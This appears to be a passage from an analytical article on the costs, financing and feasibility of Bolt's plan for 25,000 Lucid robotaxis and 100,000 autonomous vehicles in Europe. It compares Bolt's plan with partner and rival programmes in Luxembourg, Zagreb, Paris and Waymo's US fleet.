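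The number of remote workers is harder to predict. Kabanov expects people to supervise the cars remotely, according to TechCentral.ie's *Bolt wants 100,000 robotaxis across Europe* (2026), but the cost depends on how many cars each person can handle. In the earlier German example, requests for help kept six people busy for every 1,000 cars. The cost table allows for 20 people per 1,000 cars, to cover the evening rush and calls from passengers who left belongings behind. The cost advantage disappears if each person can handle only about nine cars.

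A robotaxi with a safety operator on board is worse than an ordinary taxi in this respect. If the operator earned €12 an hour, the ride would cost about €1.73 per paid km even without remote staff. Fares therefore can't cover the cost of testing with operators, and a company with a small profit can afford fewer months of it than Waymo can.

### Paying for 25,000 cars

At €60,000 each, 25,000 cars would cost €1.5 billion. That is about two thirds of Bolt's revenue in 2025, more than 19 times its operating cash flow, and about 70% of all the money investors have put into the company since 2013.

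To maintain a fleet of 25,000 cars that each last three and three-quarter years, Bolt would then have to buy about 6,700 new ones a year, at a cost of €400 million. If fares cover the costs in the example, they would also pay for these replacements, because those costs already include wear on the car.

Bolt "aims to deploy" at least 25,000 robotaxis, which could mean the total delivered or the number on the road at once. These numbers differ because taxis have short lives. If Lucid delivered 3,125 cars a year from 2028 to 2035, as in the slow schedule, Bolt would scrap the first ones in 2031 or 2032. By 2035 it would have received 25,000 but would have only about 11,700 on the road.

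Bolt has not said how it would finance the cars. If it raised the whole €1.5 billion by selling new shares, at a company value of €6 billion before the sale, the new shareholders would own 20% of Bolt. Borrowing is a more usual way to finance a fleet. If lenders covered 80% of the price, Bolt would need €300 million of its own, or almost four years of cash flow at the 2025 rate. Bolt would not need all of the money at once, because the cars would arrive over several years.

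Bolt could also lease the cars. But a leasing company has to sell each car afterwards, and by the end of a two-year lease a robotaxi would have driven 160,000 km. If the car had a steering wheel, the leasing company could remove the sensors and sell it to a family. A car without a steering wheel would have few buyers apart from other robotaxi operators, so Bolt's monthly payments would be higher.

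Uber and Waymo leave part of this work to others. Moove, which began by financing cars for drivers in Africa, raised $250 million in August at a $2.1 billion valuation to build up fleet services for the two companies' self-driving cars (Dina, 2026, *Moove raises $250m at a $2.1bn valuation to run robotaxi fleets*). Even if Moove spent all of that on cars at €60,000 each, it could buy only about 3,700. Bolt could hire a similar company, but would then have to share the profit that makes owning the fleet attractive.

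Owning the cars is riskiest when demand collapses. Ride-hailing fell by 85% during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Sequoia Capital. Bolt kept its staff, cut pay, moved people into food delivery and came out stronger than its rivals. It could do this partly because drivers owned the idle cars. If Bolt bought 25,000 cars on credit, it would owe about €460 million a year in repayments and interest, even if the cars sat idle. Two months of those payments would use as much cash as Bolt's operations generated in all of 2025.

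### The goal of 100,000 and the other suppliers

The Lucid fleet would provide a quarter of the 100,000 self-driving vehicles that Bolt wants on its platform by 2035. At the same price per car, 100,000 would cost €6 billion, about as much as the company is worth. Bolt could reach 100,000 without owning them all by letting other companies offer their robotaxis in its app for a commission, as it does with drivers today.

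The goal also covers a larger area than the Lucid plan. Browning describes the area as Europe and "the wider UNECE region", the member countries of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which include Turkey, the Caucasus and much of Central Asia. Some of the vehicles could therefore go to countries where the European Union's limits don't apply, though wages in many of those countries are low.

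Stellantis, the other carmaker in the plan, has much more experience of mass production. It ships more than 5 million vehicles a year, which is almost as many in a day as Lucid delivered in all of 2025. When Stellantis partnered with Bolt in December 2025, the two companies aimed to start producing the self-driving vehicles in 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Bolt and Stellantis Target 2028 Start for Greater Paris Autonomous Pilot*.

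Their most detailed plan is for Greater Paris. It would start in 2028 in up to five municipalities north-west of the city, with commercial rides from 2030 and a longer-term goal of about 30 municipalities. The cars might take people to railway stations, or to work or home when few buses run. Independent evaluators would examine whether the service is safe and makes economic sense. Their findings would also help in judging the Lucid fleet. The partners have asked to join an EU programme that supports self-driving projects in cities, but they still need to choose routes and get approvals.

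Pony.ai is the partner whose technology Bolt already has on the road. The two companies announced their first partnership in November 2025, when Bolt aimed to offer fully driverless cars in the EU by 2026, according to S&P Global's *Bolt partners with Pony.ai to integrate driverless cars into European taxi services* (2025). A three-way programme with Stellantis followed in June. The goal is to be ready for fully driverless operation by the end of the tests, according to WebWire's *Bolt, Pony.ai and Stellantis to launch autonomous mobility testing program in Luxembourg*.

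The June programme was to use a midsize van. The five cars now driving in Luxembourg are electric SUVs from the Chinese brand Arcfox, according to AtmoGreen Studio's *Robotaxis au Luxembourg*. Charlotte Eisner, who is responsible for the commercial side of Bolt's self-driving work, told Browning that driverless operation there was planned for 2027. She said Bolt could move faster in some other markets, but not in London in 2026.

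Bolt is behind on an earlier plan for self-driving cars. In 2020, according to Sifted, it began a research project with the University of Tartu in Estonia to bring them to its platform by 2026. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, passengers still cannot book a self-driving car through Bolt.

Having several suppliers is mainly a hedge, and a sensible one. If Lucid fails, Bolt can continue in Paris with Stellantis. If Nvidia's software performs poorly, Bolt still has Pony.ai, whose cars already drive in Zagreb with no one on board. The hedge is limited, though, because the Paris project would also use Nvidia's Hyperion and Halos, and Pony.ai is only a possible supplier of the project's software.

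The arrangement also gives Bolt some bargaining power, because a buyer who wants 100,000 vehicles can ask two carmakers for a price. But a supplier with no order from Bolt has little reason to put its best engineers on Bolt's project. Three combinations of car and software would also require three sets of spare parts, three approvals and three kinds of training for depot staff. That would be expensive for a fleet of 500 cars, though Bolt could probably afford it with 100,000.

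### What rivals have running

The driverless service in Zagreb is Europe's closest equivalent to what Bolt wants to do. Verne, a Croatian company, launched it with Pony.ai and Uber. In Zagreb, Pony.ai met the date that Bolt had set for itself, which suggests that technology is not the only reason for Bolt's delay.

Neither Browning nor Claims Journal gives the Zagreb fleet's size, service area or number of rides. The launch is good evidence that a European country will allow driverless taxis, but it provides little evidence about whether a company can run thousands of them profitably.

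Waymo is the most dangerous long-term competitor. It has plans for Munich and Madrid, and in October 2025 it announced that it would carry passengers in London in 2026. In November 2026 it was still planning the London launch and had begun to involve disability groups, according to a headline by Browning. It has also partnered with the insurer Allianz ahead of its European services. Its long safety record should help it get a good price for insurance, while Bolt will have to ask insurers to cover a new car with new software.

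Lyft, an American ride-hailing company, plans to work with the Chinese company Baidu in London. WeRide and Uber are testing 20 vans in Madrid. The table compares these fleets with Bolt's plan.

| Fleet | Cars | Stage |
|---|---:|---|
| Bolt and Pony.ai, Luxembourg | 5 | Tests with safety operators, no passengers |
| WeRide and Uber, Madrid | 20 | Tests with specialists on board |
| Waymo, United States | About 2,500 in November 2025 | Paid driverless rides |
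| Bolt and Lucid, Europe | At least 25,000 | Planned, no order |

Bolt wants at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis, ten times as many cars as Waymo had in November 2025. Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, and its fleet grew slowly for several years. The fleet then grew from about 1,500 cars in May 2025 to 2,500 in November, a rate that would almost triple it in a year.

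If Bolt launched its first Lucid robotaxis at the end of 2028 and grew as Waymo did, it would have 2,500 at the end of 2033. Tripling in each of the next two years would bring it to 22,500 at the end of 2035. The target is not absurd, but Bolt would have to match the world's most successful robotaxi company for seven years with far less money. Waymo raised $5.6 billion in a single round in 2024, more than twice as much as Bolt has ever raised.
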